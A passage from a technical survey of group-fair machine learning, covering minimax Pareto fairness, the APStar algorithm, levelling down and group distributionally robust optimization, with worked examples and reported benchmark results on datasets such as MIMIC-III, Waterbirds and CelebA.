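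Minimizing the largest risk and minimizing the gap between groups select the same efficient classifier when there are two groups, but they can conflict when there are three. For example, losses of 0.20, 0.35 and 0.20 have a smaller gap than losses of 0.10, 0.30 and 0.25, but a larger maximum.

A minimax solution can be inefficient even if every group's loss is convex. Suppose a model has one parameter $w$, one group's loss is always 0.30, and another's is $w^2$. Both losses are convex, and $w = 0.5$ is a minimax solution with losses of 0.30 and 0.25, but $w = 0$ gives 0.30 and 0. Tanji, Vaiter and Laguel (2026) are therefore too broad when they state in *Fairness-informed Pareto Optimization* that convexity makes every minimax solution efficient, which would make the restriction to $\mathcal{P}$ redundant. Their statement does hold when every group's loss is strictly convex, because averaging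 a model with one that dominates it would then lower every group's loss, including the largest. The lotteries that MinimaxFair returns have linear losses, which are convex but not strictly convex, so a minimax lottery can be inefficient.

### Finding efficient classifiers with weights

A developer can find efficient classifiers by ordinary training with a positive weight $\mu_a$ on each group:

$$h^{\mu} \in \arg\min_{h\in H}\sum_a \mu_a r_a(h).$$

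Every classifier that minimizes a weighted sum of the groups' risks, with all weights positive, is efficient, since a classifier that dominated it would have a lower sum. Martinez and colleagues show that the converse also holds when the risks and the class of models are convex, so every efficient classifier minimizes some weighted sum. The class is convex if it contains the average of any two of its classifiers, and the risks are convex if that average has a risk no higher than the mean of the two classifiers' risks. If we plot each classifier as a point, with one axis for each group's risk, the lower edge of the plot has no dents under these conditions. A straight line (or a plane, with more groups) can therefore rest against the edge at any efficient point, and its slope gives the weights. At the far ends of the edge, some weights may have to be zero. *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy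 Frontier* (2025) proves for two groups that gradually moving the weight from one group to the other traces the whole edge.

Without convexity, minimizing a weighted sum of group losses can miss the minimax choice. Suppose only three models are available, with losses of (0.10, 0.50), (0.50, 0.10) and (0.32, 0.32) for two groups. The third is efficient and is the minimax choice. But for any weights that sum to one, one of the first two has a weighted loss of at most 0.30, so weighted training never selects the third. Allowing lotteries between models restores convexity. Picking each of the first two half the time gives expected losses of (0.30, 0.30), but has all the drawbacks of lotteries.

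Martinez and colleagues argue that neural networks satisfy the condition because a large enough network can approximate any function, including the average of two others. But a network of fixed size may be unable to represent that average, and training may not find it. Logistic regression fails the condition because the average of two logistic curves is usually not a logistic curve. However, *Maximin Relative Improvement* shows that it is enough for the loss to be convex in the model's parameters over a bounded, convex set. Logistic regression with log-loss meets this requirement when its parameters are restricted to such a set.

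For readings, whether the convexity condition holds depends on the reading. If a classifier outputs a probability of approval, each group's approval rate is an average of those probabilities, and the gap between two averages is convex. The same is true of the gap in true positive rates. Precision is a ratio whose denominator changes with the classifier, so the gap in precision is generally not convex. This suggests, as an inference from the theorem's conditions, that weighted training could miss some efficient systems when predictive parity is one of the readings.

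### Where the conflict between groups comes from

With unlimited data and no restriction on the model, Martinez and colleagues derive the best predictor for any weights. It is an average of the groups' own best predictors:

$$h^{\mu}(x)=\frac{\sum_a \mu_a\,p(x\mid a)\,p(y\mid x,a)}{\sum_a \mu_a\,p(x\mid a)}.$$

A group counts for more when its weight is larger and when the features $x$ are more common among its members. Under the Brier score, which is the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the actual outcome, the loss of group $a$ is

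$$r_a(\mu)=\underbrace{E\big[\lVert \delta^Y-p(y\mid X,a)\rVert^2\big]}_{\text{noise}}+\underbrace{E\big[\lVert p(y\mid X,a)-h^{\mu}(X)\rVert^2\big]}_{\text{distance from the group's best predictor}},$$

where $\delta^Y$ is a vector with a 1 for the actual outcome and a 0 for the others, and both averages run over members of the group. The first term is the loss that would remain even if the lender knew the true probabilities for that group. Only the second depends on the weights. Log-loss splits in the same way, with a different measure of distance.

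Suppose 90% of group A and 60% of group B would repay a loan, but the lender knows nothing that distinguishes one applicant from another. The lender therefore has to predict the same probability of repayment for everyone.

| Predicted probability | Loss of group A | Loss of group B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.180 | 0.660 |
| 0.75 | 0.225 | 0.525 |
| 0.60 | 0.360 | 0.480 |
| 0.50 | 0.500 | 0.500 |

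The noise is 0.18 for group A and 0.48 for group B. Predictions from 0.60 to 0.90 are Pareto efficient, and the minimax Pareto choice is 0.60, which is the best prediction for group B.

The conflict disappears in two cases. If the outcome is independent of the group once the features are known, both groups have the same best predictor. If the features identify the group, one model can use each group's best predictor for its members. In a segregated city, adding postcodes to the data might let the lender predict 0.90 for group A and 0.60 for group B. This would leave only the losses due to noise, 0.18 and 0.48, and only features that better predict who repays in group B could lower the second. But a postcode used this way is a proxy for group membership, and the lender may have no legal right to use it. Neither case seems to apply to readings, because every reading applies to every applicant.

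### APStar

Once weights stand for classifiers, the remaining task is to find the weights with the smallest worst-group loss. APStar, short for Approximate Projection onto Star Sets, begins by fitting a classifier to some starting weights. It records the largest group loss as $\bar r$, the value to beat, and then repeats three steps:

1. Mark every group whose current loss is at least $\bar r$.
2. Move the weights towards $u$, which divides all the weight equally among the marked groups: $\mu \leftarrow (1-s)\mu + s\,u$, where $s=\dfrac{1-\alpha}{(K-1)\alpha+1}$.
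3. Fit a new classifier. If its largest group loss is below $\bar r$, save the classifier and lower $\bar r$ to that loss.

The constant $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1. The counter $K$ starts at 1 and grows each round, so the steps shrink, but a success can reset $K$ to a smaller value. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the value used in the experiments, $s$ is $1/(K+1)$, so the first step goes halfway. In the lending example, equal weights give a prediction of 0.75. The first step moves the weights to 0.25 on group A and 0.75 on group B, which lowers the prediction to 0.675 and group B's loss from 0.525 to 0.491.

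The name refers to star-shaped sets of weights. Each group has a set containing the weights that bring its loss below $\bar r$. The set is star-shaped because moving from any of these weights straight towards full weight on that group keeps its loss below $\bar r$. The weights that improve on $\bar r$ lie where all the groups' sets overlap.

Unlike MinimaxFair, APStar returns a single saved classifier, so an auditor can test exactly what the bank will run. Martinez and colleagues have no proof that APStar converges, but they show that its weights always remain valid, that unsuccessful steps shrink towards zero while the algorithm can still reach any valid weights, and that it cannot settle on a set of marked groups that gives no improvement. A full proof would also need to rule out endless cycles, which they concede could occur in "pathological cases". In simulations with randomly generated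 star-shaped sets for three groups, APStar always found a solution, and on average it needed fewer rounds than random search or the multiplicative weights used by Chen and colleagues. However, random shapes may be easier than those in real training problems.

Diana and colleagues also object that APStar requires knowledge of the distributions behind the data and offers no way to relax the minimax condition. The first objection applies only to the version of APStar that estimates each group's distribution and plugs the estimates into the formula for $h^{\mu}$. The other version trains one model on the weighted loss.

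### Equal losses and levelling down

In the lending example, only a prediction of 0.50 gives both groups the same loss. That loss is 0.50, and both groups would do better with a prediction of 0.60. Martinez and colleagues prove that a classifier with equal losses across groups can never give any group a lower loss than their minimax classifier does. If every group has the same loss, that loss is also the maximum, so it cannot be lower than the minimax value. Under the minimax classifier, no group's loss is higher than that value.

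Adding errors for group A to the minimax classifier until the two groups' error rates match would leave both at 0.48 instead of 0.50, but it would still raise group A's error rate by 0.12 without helping group B.

Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell criticize this kind of equality, which they call levelling down, in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023). They trace it to the habit of defining fairness as a small gap between groups. A cancer-screening system, for example, could close a gap in detection rates by missing more cancers in the group it serves best. Mittelstadt and his co-authors prefer a minimum acceptable rate for every group. Such a minimum, like a cap on each group's loss, gives a developer no reason to make any group worse off.

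There is evidence that common methods level down. Tanji and colleagues trained logistic regressions on three samples of US employment data with an increasingly heavy penalty for unfairness. In all three, the models moved well away from the efficient set for men and women, so a different model could have served one sex better without harming the other. In the COMPAS comparison, equalizing error rates also left every group worse off than minimax did. *Intersectional and Marginal Debiasing in Prediction Models for Emergency Admissions* avoids the problem by optimizing overall accuracy while minimizing the highest rate of missed admissions in any subgroup, instead of equalizing the rates.

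Egalitarian philosophers have answers to the levelling-down objection. *Egalitarianism Defended* (Temkin, 2003) challenges the principle behind it, roughly that one outcome cannot be better than another in any respect unless it is better for someone. Temkin's *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection* also concludes that egalitarians can resist the objection. Egalitarians can also value things besides equality, and say that losses of 0.50 and 0.50 are better in one respect, equality, but worse overall. This defence of egalitarianism is coherent, but it gives the lender no reason to predict 0.50.

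A more practical reply is that the loss does not measure everything that matters. O'Neill's *What Should Egalitarians Believe?* argues that egalitarians first need an account of the different ways inequality can be bad. If unequal error rates mark members of group B as second-class customers, equal rates might benefit them in a way the Brier score does not capture. The lemma shows only that equality lowers no group's measured loss. It also assumes trustworthy labels, as Martinez and colleagues acknowledge. If past discrimination has distorted the labels, a higher loss may not be a harm.

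The lemma also does not apply to every fairness measure. A lender who approves more people in group B to equalize approval rates may make more mistakes, but some of those people get loans they wanted. The levelling-down objection is therefore strongest where the loss measures something everyone wants to avoid, such as a missed cancer, and much weaker where errors help some of the people they affect.

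The lemma should also hold for readings whose losses are on a common scale, because its proof uses only the maximum. The egalitarian replies are harder to extend. Readings are not people with claims against one another, so it is hard to see why anyone would want a system to do equally badly under all of them.

### The experiments

Martinez and colleagues tested their method on four datasets, each split five times into training, validation and test data. The most dramatic results come from MIMIC-III, which contains records from intensive-care patients at a Boston hospital. A neural network predicted whether patients would die, using statistics on the 10,000 most frequent words in clinical notes from their first 48 hours. The eight groups combined age (under or over 55), ethnicity (white or nonwhite) and outcome (survived or died). Younger nonwhite patients who died were the smallest group,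 at 0.4% of the data, and older white survivors were the largest, at 57%.

| Method | Accuracy over all patients | Average of the eight groups | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average-loss training | 89.5% | 61.9% | 19.0% |
| Sampling all groups equally | 79.4% | 77.5% | 66.8% |
| Minimax Pareto | 76.2% | 78.3% | 72.6% |
| Minimax Pareto, then equalizing accuracy | 72.4% | 72.3% | 72.0% |

Minimax Pareto training raised the worst group's accuracy by 53.6 percentage points but lowered overall accuracy by 13.3 points. Sampling the groups equally, a simpler method, achieved 47.8 points of that gain and lowered overall accuracy by 10.1 points. Compared with equal sampling, minimax Pareto training therefore raised the worst group's accuracy by a further 5.8 points and reduced overall accuracy by another 3.2.

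Defining the groups partly by outcome also changes what the improvement means. In a group of patients who died, accuracy is the share of deaths that the model predicted. The model trained on average loss predicted 19% to 35% of deaths across the four groups of patients who died, and it was correct for about 98% or more of survivors. Most of the gain must therefore come from predicting death more often, with more false alarms, rather than from treating ages or ethnicities more equally. That could still be worthwhile in a hospital, but it is weak evidence about demographic fairness.

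The last row of the table shows a mild case of levelling down. Trying to equalize accuracy across the eight groups lowered their average by six points without improving accuracy for the worst group. It also left a gap of 11.4 points between the best and worst groups.

In the experiment on HAM10000, a dataset of over 10,000 images of seven types of skin lesion, the groups were the diagnoses. A classifier trained to minimize average loss identified only 2.6% of dermatofibromas, a benign growth that makes up 1.1% of the images. Minimax Pareto training raised the lowest accuracy for any diagnosis to 63.9%. It also raised accuracy on melanomas, the most dangerous type in the set, from 43.7% to 67.5%, while accuracy on ordinary moles fell from 93.7% to 64.1%. Equal sampling had a higher average accuracy across the seven diagnoses, at 70.1% against 66.7% for minimax Pareto training.

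The two datasets with purely demographic groups show much smaller effects. The Adult dataset contains 1994 census records for 32,561 people, and the task was to predict whether each person earned over $50,000. With four groups defined by sex and ethnicity, the worst group's accuracy was 80.6% for ordinary logistic regression and 80.9% for the minimax Pareto network, a difference smaller than the variation between splits. The gain may be small because the worst-off group's loss is mostly noise, which reweighting can do little to reduce. The decomposition suggests this explanation, but the experiment did not test it.

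On German Credit, the minimax Pareto version of logistic regression reduced women's log-loss from 0.607 to 0.565. But the dataset has only 1,000 people, so each test set includes about 60 women, and the ordinary model's result varied by about 0.1 between splits. Across the experiments, gains were large where average-loss training had nearly ignored a rare outcome, and small or absent for groups defined only by sex or ethnicity.

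### Looking past the worst-off group

Efficient systems can still tie on their highest loss. For example, losses of (0.30, 0.24, 0.02) and (0.30, 0.20, 0.10) have the same maximum, and neither dominates the other. Diana and colleagues choose the system with the lower overall loss, which is the first if the groups are equally large. *Lexicographically Fair Learning* selects the second, because it minimizes the highest loss, then the second highest among the systems that remain, and so on. Any exact solution to this problem is efficient, since a system that dominated it would come earlier in the order.

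However, the exact definition is very sensitive to small errors. Suppose model 1 has losses of (0.50, 0.50, 0) and model 2 has losses of (0.52, 0, 0.50). Only model 1 achieves the minimax value of 0.50, so it is the lexicographic solution. If the developer overestimates that value by 0.01, a lottery that uses each model half the time becomes acceptable, with losses of (0.51, 0.25, 0.25). Compared with model 1, the lottery halves the second group's loss but raises the third group's from 0 to 0.25. If the gap between the models' largest losses were smaller, a proportionally smaller error would have the same effect.

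*Lexicographically Fair Learning* therefore defines approximate solutions to allow for such errors at each stage, and proves that they carry over to new people when every group has enough data. Its algorithms limit the sum of the losses for every set of two groups, every set of three, and so on, because constraints on the second or third highest loss alone are not convex. With 20 groups there are about a million such sets, but for each size $k$ the algorithms only need to check the set with the largest total, which they can find by sorting the groups by loss and taking the top $k$.

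### Newer algorithms

More recent work supplies some of the guarantees that APStar lacks, though only for certain problems. Tanji and colleagues' method, BADR, lets the developer choose any smooth measure of unfairness and searches for the weights that minimize it:

$$\min_{\mu}\ \mathrm{Fair}(h^{\mu})\quad\text{where}\quad h^{\mu}\in\arg\min_{h}\sum_a\mu_a r_a(h).$$

BADR cannot level down, meaning it cannot harm one group without helping another, because every candidate model minimizes a weighted sum of the groups' losses. The proof of convergence requires strongly convex losses, as in logistic regression with a standard penalty on large coefficients, and it shows only that the search approaches a point where small changes in the weights no longer help. In tests with seven fairness measures, BADR improved the chosen measure over minimax training and equal sampling without reducing accuracy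 on test data. The chosen measure could be one reading of fairness, but if a developer must satisfy that reading, there may be no Pareto-efficient model that meets the tolerance.

Park, Vlaski and Hanzo (2025), in *Scalable Min-Max Optimization via Primal-Dual Exact Pareto Optimization*, look for a point where all the weighted losses $r_kJ_k$ are equal and no alternative is better on every one. They prove that if their algorithm converges and the losses are convex, the result is minimax optimal. In synthetic tests, the algorithm scaled much better with the number of losses than the standard method of always reducing the largest one. Setting each $r_k$ to one divided by a reading's tolerance makes the largest weighted loss the scaled maximum in the worst-case verdict.

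However, an efficient point with equal losses may not exist. In the lending example, losses are equal only at a prediction of 0.50, where raising the prediction would help both groups, so the algorithm has no point to converge to. Park and colleagues also use a weaker definition of efficiency, one that excludes a system only if an alternative is better for *every* group. By that definition, the losses of (0.30, 0.30, 0.30) at the start of this section count as efficient, even when (0.30, 0.10, 0.05) is available.

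*Maximin Relative Improvement* addresses the noise term in the decomposition by scoring each group by its share of the possible improvement over a baseline. Minimizing the largest group regret instead of the largest loss also ignores noise. The paper tests this on income data from North Dakota, with age as the only feature, where nonwhite workers had about ten times as much potential improvement as white workers. Minimizing regret gave nonwhite workers 82% of their possible improvement but left white workers worse off than the baseline, at −74%, while the new criterion gave both groups 57%. The paper suggests using the criterion for different evaluation metrics as well as groups, which is close to using it for readings. But with more than two groups, its solutions can again be inefficient, and the paper uses the lexicographic rule to choose among them.

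## Distributionally robust optimization: training against a set of possible populations

Minimax training protects a fixed list of groups. Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) replaces the list with an *uncertainty set* $\mathcal{Q}$, a collection of populations that the system might meet after training. The developer looks for model parameters $\theta$ that make the largest expected loss over the set as small as possible:

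$$\min_{\theta}\ \sup_{Q\in\mathcal{Q}}\ \mathbb{E}_{z\sim Q}[\ell(\theta;z)].$$

Here $z$ is an example, such as an applicant's features and outcome, and $\ell$ is the loss. If $\mathcal{Q}$ contains only the training distribution $P$, this is average-loss training. A larger set gives a broader guarantee, but training may have to account for populations that will never occur.

### Three kinds of uncertainty set

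One common choice for the set of possible populations is a ball, which contains every distribution within some distance of the training data. If the distance is a divergence, such as the chi-square divergence, it compares the probabilities that two distributions give to the same examples. A divergence ball around the data therefore contains only reweightings of the examples already in it, as Jo, Kim and Chae (2025) point out in *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets*. The Wasserstein distance measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other, so a Wasserstein ball can also include distributions with new examples, such as applicants whose incomes differ slightly from anyone's in the data.

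Another choice is conditional value at risk (CVaR), a measure borrowed from finance. The adversary picks the worst share $\alpha$ of the examples, and the objective is their average loss. This means $Q$ may give no example more than $1/\alpha$ times its original probability. Suppose five equally likely examples have losses of 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.6 and 1.0, with a mean of 0.4. With $\alpha = 0.4$, the adversary can raise each example's probability from 0.2 to at most 0.5, so it puts half the weight on 0.6 and half on 1.0, for an average loss of 0.8. Setting $\alpha = 1$ would give the mean, and $\alpha = 0.2$ would give the largest loss, 1.0.

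In group DRO, the set contains all mixtures of named groups, $\sum_g q_g P_g$, where $P_g$ is the distribution of group $g$ and the weights $q_g$ are non-negative and add up to one. Suppose three of the five examples belong to group A and two to group B. The table shows the weights each adversary would choose.

| Loss (group) | Average-loss training | Worst 40% | Chi-square ball, radius 1.5 | Mixtures of A and B |
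|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (A) | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 (B) | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.2 (A) | 0.2 | 0 | 0.045 | 0 |
| 0.6 (A) | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.333 | 0 |
| 1.0 (B) | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.622 | 0.5 |
| Expected loss | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.55 |

The worst mixture of named groups is always a single group (or a tie), because a weighted average cannot exceed its largest member. Here that group is B, with a loss of 0.55 against 0.30 for A. Group DRO therefore minimizes the same quantity as MinimaxFair. The distributional view adds that if the proportions of the groups later change but the people within each group stay the same, the expected loss will never exceed that of the worst group.

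### Protecting groups that nobody has named

A speech-recognition company may not know its users' accents, so it can't list the accent groups. CVaR still protects any group that is large enough. If a group makes up at least 40% of the population, each member's share of the group is at most $1/0.4$ times their share of the population, so the group is one of the distributions in the uncertainty set. In the example, no group that large can have an average loss above 0.8.

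Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, apply the same idea with a chi-square ball. If the smallest group has a share of $\alpha_{\min}$, a ball of radius $(1/\alpha_{\min}-1)^2$ contains every group. (A short calculation shows that $1/\alpha_{\min}-1$ is enough. For a group of 10%, that is a radius of 9 instead of 81, which gives a less pessimistic bound.) The developer then minimizes, over both $\theta$ and a threshold $\eta$,

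$$C\,\Big(\mathbb{E}_P\big[\max(\ell(\theta;z)-\eta,\,0)^2\big]\Big)^{1/2}+\eta,$$

where the constant $C$ grows as the smallest group shrinks. Examples with a loss below $\eta$ have no effect, and the influence of the others grows with their distance above it. In the table, the best threshold is about 0.14, so the two examples with losses of 0.1 get no weight.

Hashimoto and colleagues worried about a feedback loop in which people who get poor service leave, the next model has less data from their group, and the service gets worse still. In their simulation, two groups started with the same number of users and similar accuracy. Under average-loss training, one group usually lost accuracy rapidly after about 300 rounds of retraining, while under DRO its accuracy stayed near 80%. They also trained autocomplete systems on 366,361 tweets in African-American and Standard American English, and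 asked 1,000 crowd workers to type tweets with them. For the minority dialect, DRO raised median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5, and the share of users who would stay from 0.70 to 0.85. The workers copied assigned tweets, and the changes over time were simulated from their answers, so this is only indirect evidence about real users leaving.

The protection is also loose. The worst 40% in the example combines one person from group A with one from group B, and their average loss of 0.8 is well above that of either group. Training may therefore focus on people who have nothing in common except high losses, some of which may just be labelling errors. Hashimoto and colleagues therefore consider the method unsuitable for high-stakes decisions such as loans and admissions, where the groups that need protection are often known.

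### Why reweighting examples does little for classification

With 0/1 loss, which counts mistakes, the guarantee for unnamed groups is nearly empty. A classifier that is wrong about a share $e$ of people has an average loss of $\min(e/\alpha, 1)$ over the worst-off share $\alpha$. At $\alpha = 0.4$, error rates of 10% and 20% become worst-case losses of 25% and 50%. The classifier with fewer mistakes overall has the lower worst-case loss, even if all its mistakes fall on one minority.

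Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016) prove a general version of this for divergence balls in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* The worst-case error rate ranks classifiers in the same order as the ordinary error rate, except that all classifiers with a worst-case rate of 1 are tied. Training with a smoother loss does not avoid the problem. For classifiers with a single numerical output, Hu and colleagues show that a solution of the robust problem also solves ordinary training with a steeper loss, which is more sensitive to outliers.

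Their argument breaks down when the adversary can reweight only whole groups, because it then matters where the mistakes fall. For a chi-square ball of modest radius $\delta$ around the groups' original proportions $p_g$, the worst-case risk is

$$R(\theta)+\sqrt{\delta}\,\sqrt{\sum_g p_g\,\big(R_g(\theta)-R(\theta)\big)^2},$$

where $R$ is the overall risk and $R_g$ the risk of group $g$. With two equally large groups and risks of 0.1 and 0.3, this gives 0.25 at $\delta = 0.25$ and 0.30 at $\delta = 1$, which is the risk of the worst group. The radius therefore lets a developer choose a point between average-loss and minimax training.

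Hu and colleagues showed this difference with linear models on the Adult census data. They used the two income classes as groups and measured the worst-case error over a limited range of class proportions. It was 30.4% under average-loss training, 30.4% when the adversary could reweight individual examples, and 19.1% when it could reweight only the classes. The ordinary error rates were 15.3%, 15.4% and 18.7%. Restricting the adversary made the classifier more robust but raised its ordinary error by about three points.

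### Group DRO one example at a time

MinimaxFair fits a complete model in every round, which is impractical for a large neural network. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, instead update the model and the weights together. Each step of their algorithm has three parts:

1. Choose a group $g$ at random, with equal probability for each, and draw one example from it.
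2. Multiply the group's weight $q_g$ by $\exp(\eta_q\,\ell(\theta;z))$, then rescale all the weights to sum to one.
3. Update the model with $\theta\leftarrow\theta-\eta_\theta\,q_g\nabla\ell(\theta;z)$.

Suppose groups A and B each have a weight of 0.5, $\eta_q$ is 0.1, and an example from B has a loss of 1.0. B's weight rises to $0.5e^{0.1}/(0.5+0.5e^{0.1}) = 0.525$, and the model's parameters move 0.525 times as far as in an ordinary step to reduce the loss on that example. In practice, each step uses a batch of examples. An earlier algorithm trained only on the group with the worst average loss at each step, but Sagawa and colleagues found that it was sometimes unstable. Training with their gradual weight updates takes less than 5% longer than ordinary training.

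For convex losses, they prove that the average of the parameters over $T$ steps approaches the minimax solution, with an expected error of at most

$$2m\sqrt{\frac{10\,(B_\Theta^2B_\nabla^2+B_\ell^2\log m)}{T}},$$

where $m$ is the number of groups and the $B$ terms limit the size of the parameters, gradients and losses. The proof rests on the same kind of exponential weights as MinimaxFair's. Because $m$ stands outside the square root, doubling the number of groups requires at least four times as many steps for the same guarantee. MinimaxFair's number of rounds grows only with the logarithm, but each of its rounds fits a whole model. Neural networks have non-convex losses, so neither guarantee covers them, and the case for group DRO there depends on experiments.

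### What a perfect fit leaves for the adversary

Sagawa and colleagues used three datasets in which a misleading clue usually predicts the right answer. In Waterbirds, which they assembled from existing photographs, 95% of waterbirds appear against water and 95% of landbirds against land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. In CelebA, the model must recognize blond hair in celebrity portraits, and 1,387 of the 162,770 training images show blond men. In MultiNLI, the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Words such as "never" are common in the contradictions, and only 1,521 of the 206,175 training pairs have such a word and a second sentence that follows from the first.

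A model that relies on the clue will do well on average but badly on these small groups. The table shows the worst group's accuracy on new data, in percent.

| Training | Objective | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard settings, to a near-perfect fit | average loss | 60.0 | 41.1 | 65.7 |
| | group DRO | 76.9 | 41.1 | 66.4 |
| Strong penalty on large parameters | average loss | 21.3 | 37.8 | – |
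| | group DRO | 84.6 | 86.7 | – |
| Early stopping | average loss | 6.7 | 25.0 | 66.0 |
| | group DRO | 86.0 | 88.3 | 77.7 |

With standard settings, group DRO made no difference on CelebA and hardly any on MultiNLI. The networks were large enough to classify nearly every training example correctly, so the training loss was close to zero in every group. If all the groups have a loss of zero, so does every mixture of them, and the adversary has nothing to gain by moving weight. The model trained on average loss is then already a minimax solution on the training data. It fails on new blond men because it memorized the 1,387 in the training set instead of learning to ignore sex. (Waterbirds is an exception, with a gain of 17 points despite a perfect fit. The weights can still affect which perfect fit the network reaches, which may explain it.)

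Regularization, meaning any method that stops a model from fitting its training data too closely, restores the trade-off between groups. With a strong penalty on large parameters, average-loss training fit the smallest groups poorly, and its worst-group accuracy on the Waterbirds training data was only 35.7%. Group DRO kept it at 97.5%, and most of this accuracy carried over to new images. Early stopping had a similar effect, and with it group DRO's average accuracy was less than three points below that of average-loss training on all three datasets. The penalty did not help on MultiNLI.

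Even a regularized model may overfit its small groups. In the Waterbirds model with the strong penalty, accuracy fell by 15.4 points between training and test data for the smallest group, but by 1.0 point for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore add $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to the training loss of each group, where $n_g$ is its size and $C$ is a constant the developer tunes. With $C = 2$, this adds 0.27 for a group of 56 and 0.03 for one of 3,498, so the adversary gives more weight to the small group. On Waterbirds, this adjustment raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% but lowered average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%.

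The groups do not have to be exactly right for the method to help. In another test on CelebA, the developers gave the algorithm the label "wearing lipstick" in place of sex, along with four irrelevant attributes such as eyeglasses, which made 64 groups. Accuracy on the worst of the four original groups was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% when the algorithm was given the correct groups and 37.8% with average-loss training.

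### Does simple balancing do as well?

A much simpler remedy is to give every group equal weight, either by sampling equally from each group or by discarding examples until all groups are the same size. In Sagawa and colleagues' comparison, equal sampling reached a worst-group accuracy of 88.0% on Waterbirds, against 91.4% for group DRO and 63.7% for average-loss training. On CelebA the figures were 83.3%, 88.9% and 47.8%, in the same order. Equal sampling failed only on MultiNLI, where it reached 64.8% against 77.7% for group DRO.

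Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) repeated the comparison with more tuning in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*. They tried 50 combinations of settings for each method and dataset, and ran each one five times. They also added the CivilComments dataset, where the task is to detect toxic comments and the groups depend on whether a comment mentions certain identities.

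| Method (worst-group accuracy, %) | CelebA | Waterbirds | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average-loss training | 79.7 | 85.5 | 67.6 | 61.3 | 73.5 |
| Sampling groups equally | 84.3 | 87.6 | 69.6 | 72.0 | 78.4 |
| Discarding data to equalize groups | 85.6 | 89.1 | 68.9 | 71.8 | 78.8 |
| Group DRO | 86.9 | 87.1 | 78.0 | 69.9 | 80.5 |

Group DRO was clearly better than the balancing methods only on MultiNLI. The other differences were within the variation between runs. Discarding data was about seven times as fast, although on Waterbirds it left only 224 of the 4,795 images. Average-loss training reached 79.7% on CelebA, where Sagawa and colleagues had reported 47.8%, so much of the original advantage of group DRO seems to have come from the baseline's settings.

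Balancing weights groups by size, while group DRO weights them by loss. The two should agree when the small groups are also the hard ones and differ when some small groups are easy, which may be why MultiNLI stands out. *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022) also gives theoretical support for discarding data, proving that balancing can reduce worst-group error for a type of linear classifier when the data are heavy-tailed (extreme values are fairly common).

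Idrissi and colleagues used group labels to choose the final model for all these methods, selecting settings by worst-group accuracy on a labelled validation set. When they selected by average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy fell by 10 to 24 points across the methods, and by 15 points for group DRO. Group labels mattered more for choosing the model than for training it.

Fairness constraints have the same overfitting problem as group DRO. Delaney, Fu and colleagues (2024), who built the fairness toolkit *OxonFair*, trained a decision tree on the Adult dataset using an existing method meant to equalize true positive rates across groups. The tree classified its training data perfectly, so there was no gap between groups for the method to correct. On test data, the gap was 8.8 percentage points. Enforcing the constraint on held-out data instead reduced the gap to 1.1 points and kept test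 accuracy at 81%.

### Comparisons since 2025

Recent work has not shown that plain group DRO is generally better than balancing. When text comes from several sources, a model can learn to recognize the source and use it to predict the label, for example by guessing a diagnosis from which hospital wrote the note. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (Tan, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) compared 19 methods on such text, including group DRO, and found that removing the correlation between source and label from the training data was still a strong baseline.

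Konti, Tschand and colleagues (2026) report modest gains over average-loss training in *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness*. Using only the features that all groups shared, group DRO raised worst-group accuracy from 65.0% to 66.5% when predicting cardiovascular disease in a US health survey, and from 64.4% to 65.9% in a dataset from four heart clinics.

Newer methods often do better than group DRO on the standard benchmarks. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) reports that its method, which changes how the network represents images internally, had the highest worst-group accuracy of those it compared on Waterbirds and CelebA. However, all the methods in that comparison, including those that train without group labels, used worst-group accuracy to choose the final model. In *Reproducibility study on how to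 find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) tested a harder setting, with small datasets in which the misleading clue was just as strong in the validation data as in the training data. Methods that first identify which features a model relies on generally did better than group DRO and a balancing method, but the validation data had so few minority examples that choosing between models became unreliable for all the methods.

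Another line of work questions whether the training examples represent each group. Group DRO allows group proportions to change but assumes that each $P_g$ is known, which is optimistic when a group has 56 examples. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025) raises the same objection to balancing, since giving more weight to a few examples does not make them more varied. It adds that the groups become even smaller when the data contain several misleading clues.

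Jo and colleagues respond by putting a Wasserstein ball around each group's training data. Their uncertainty set contains every mixture $\sum_g q_gQ_g$ in which each $Q_g$ lies within $\epsilon/\sqrt{n_g}$ of that group's data, so groups with fewer examples get larger balls. The distance uses the network's internal representation of an image instead of its pixels, and the adversary cannot change the label. Jo and colleagues report strong results when the minority examples differ between training and testing, a change under which earlier methods consistently failed.

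Konti, Shen and colleagues (2025) tested a similar method in *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty*. They predicted income on the Adult dataset, with six groups defined by race and income class. The training data contained equal numbers of people at each level of education, while the test data kept the original proportions.

| Method | Average accuracy of the six groups | Worst group |
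|---|---|---|
| Average-loss training | 54.7% | 8.2% |
| One Wasserstein ball around all the data | 51.7% | 2.9% |
| Group DRO | 69.5% | 56.1% |
| Group DRO with a ball inside each group | 71.5% | 61.3% |

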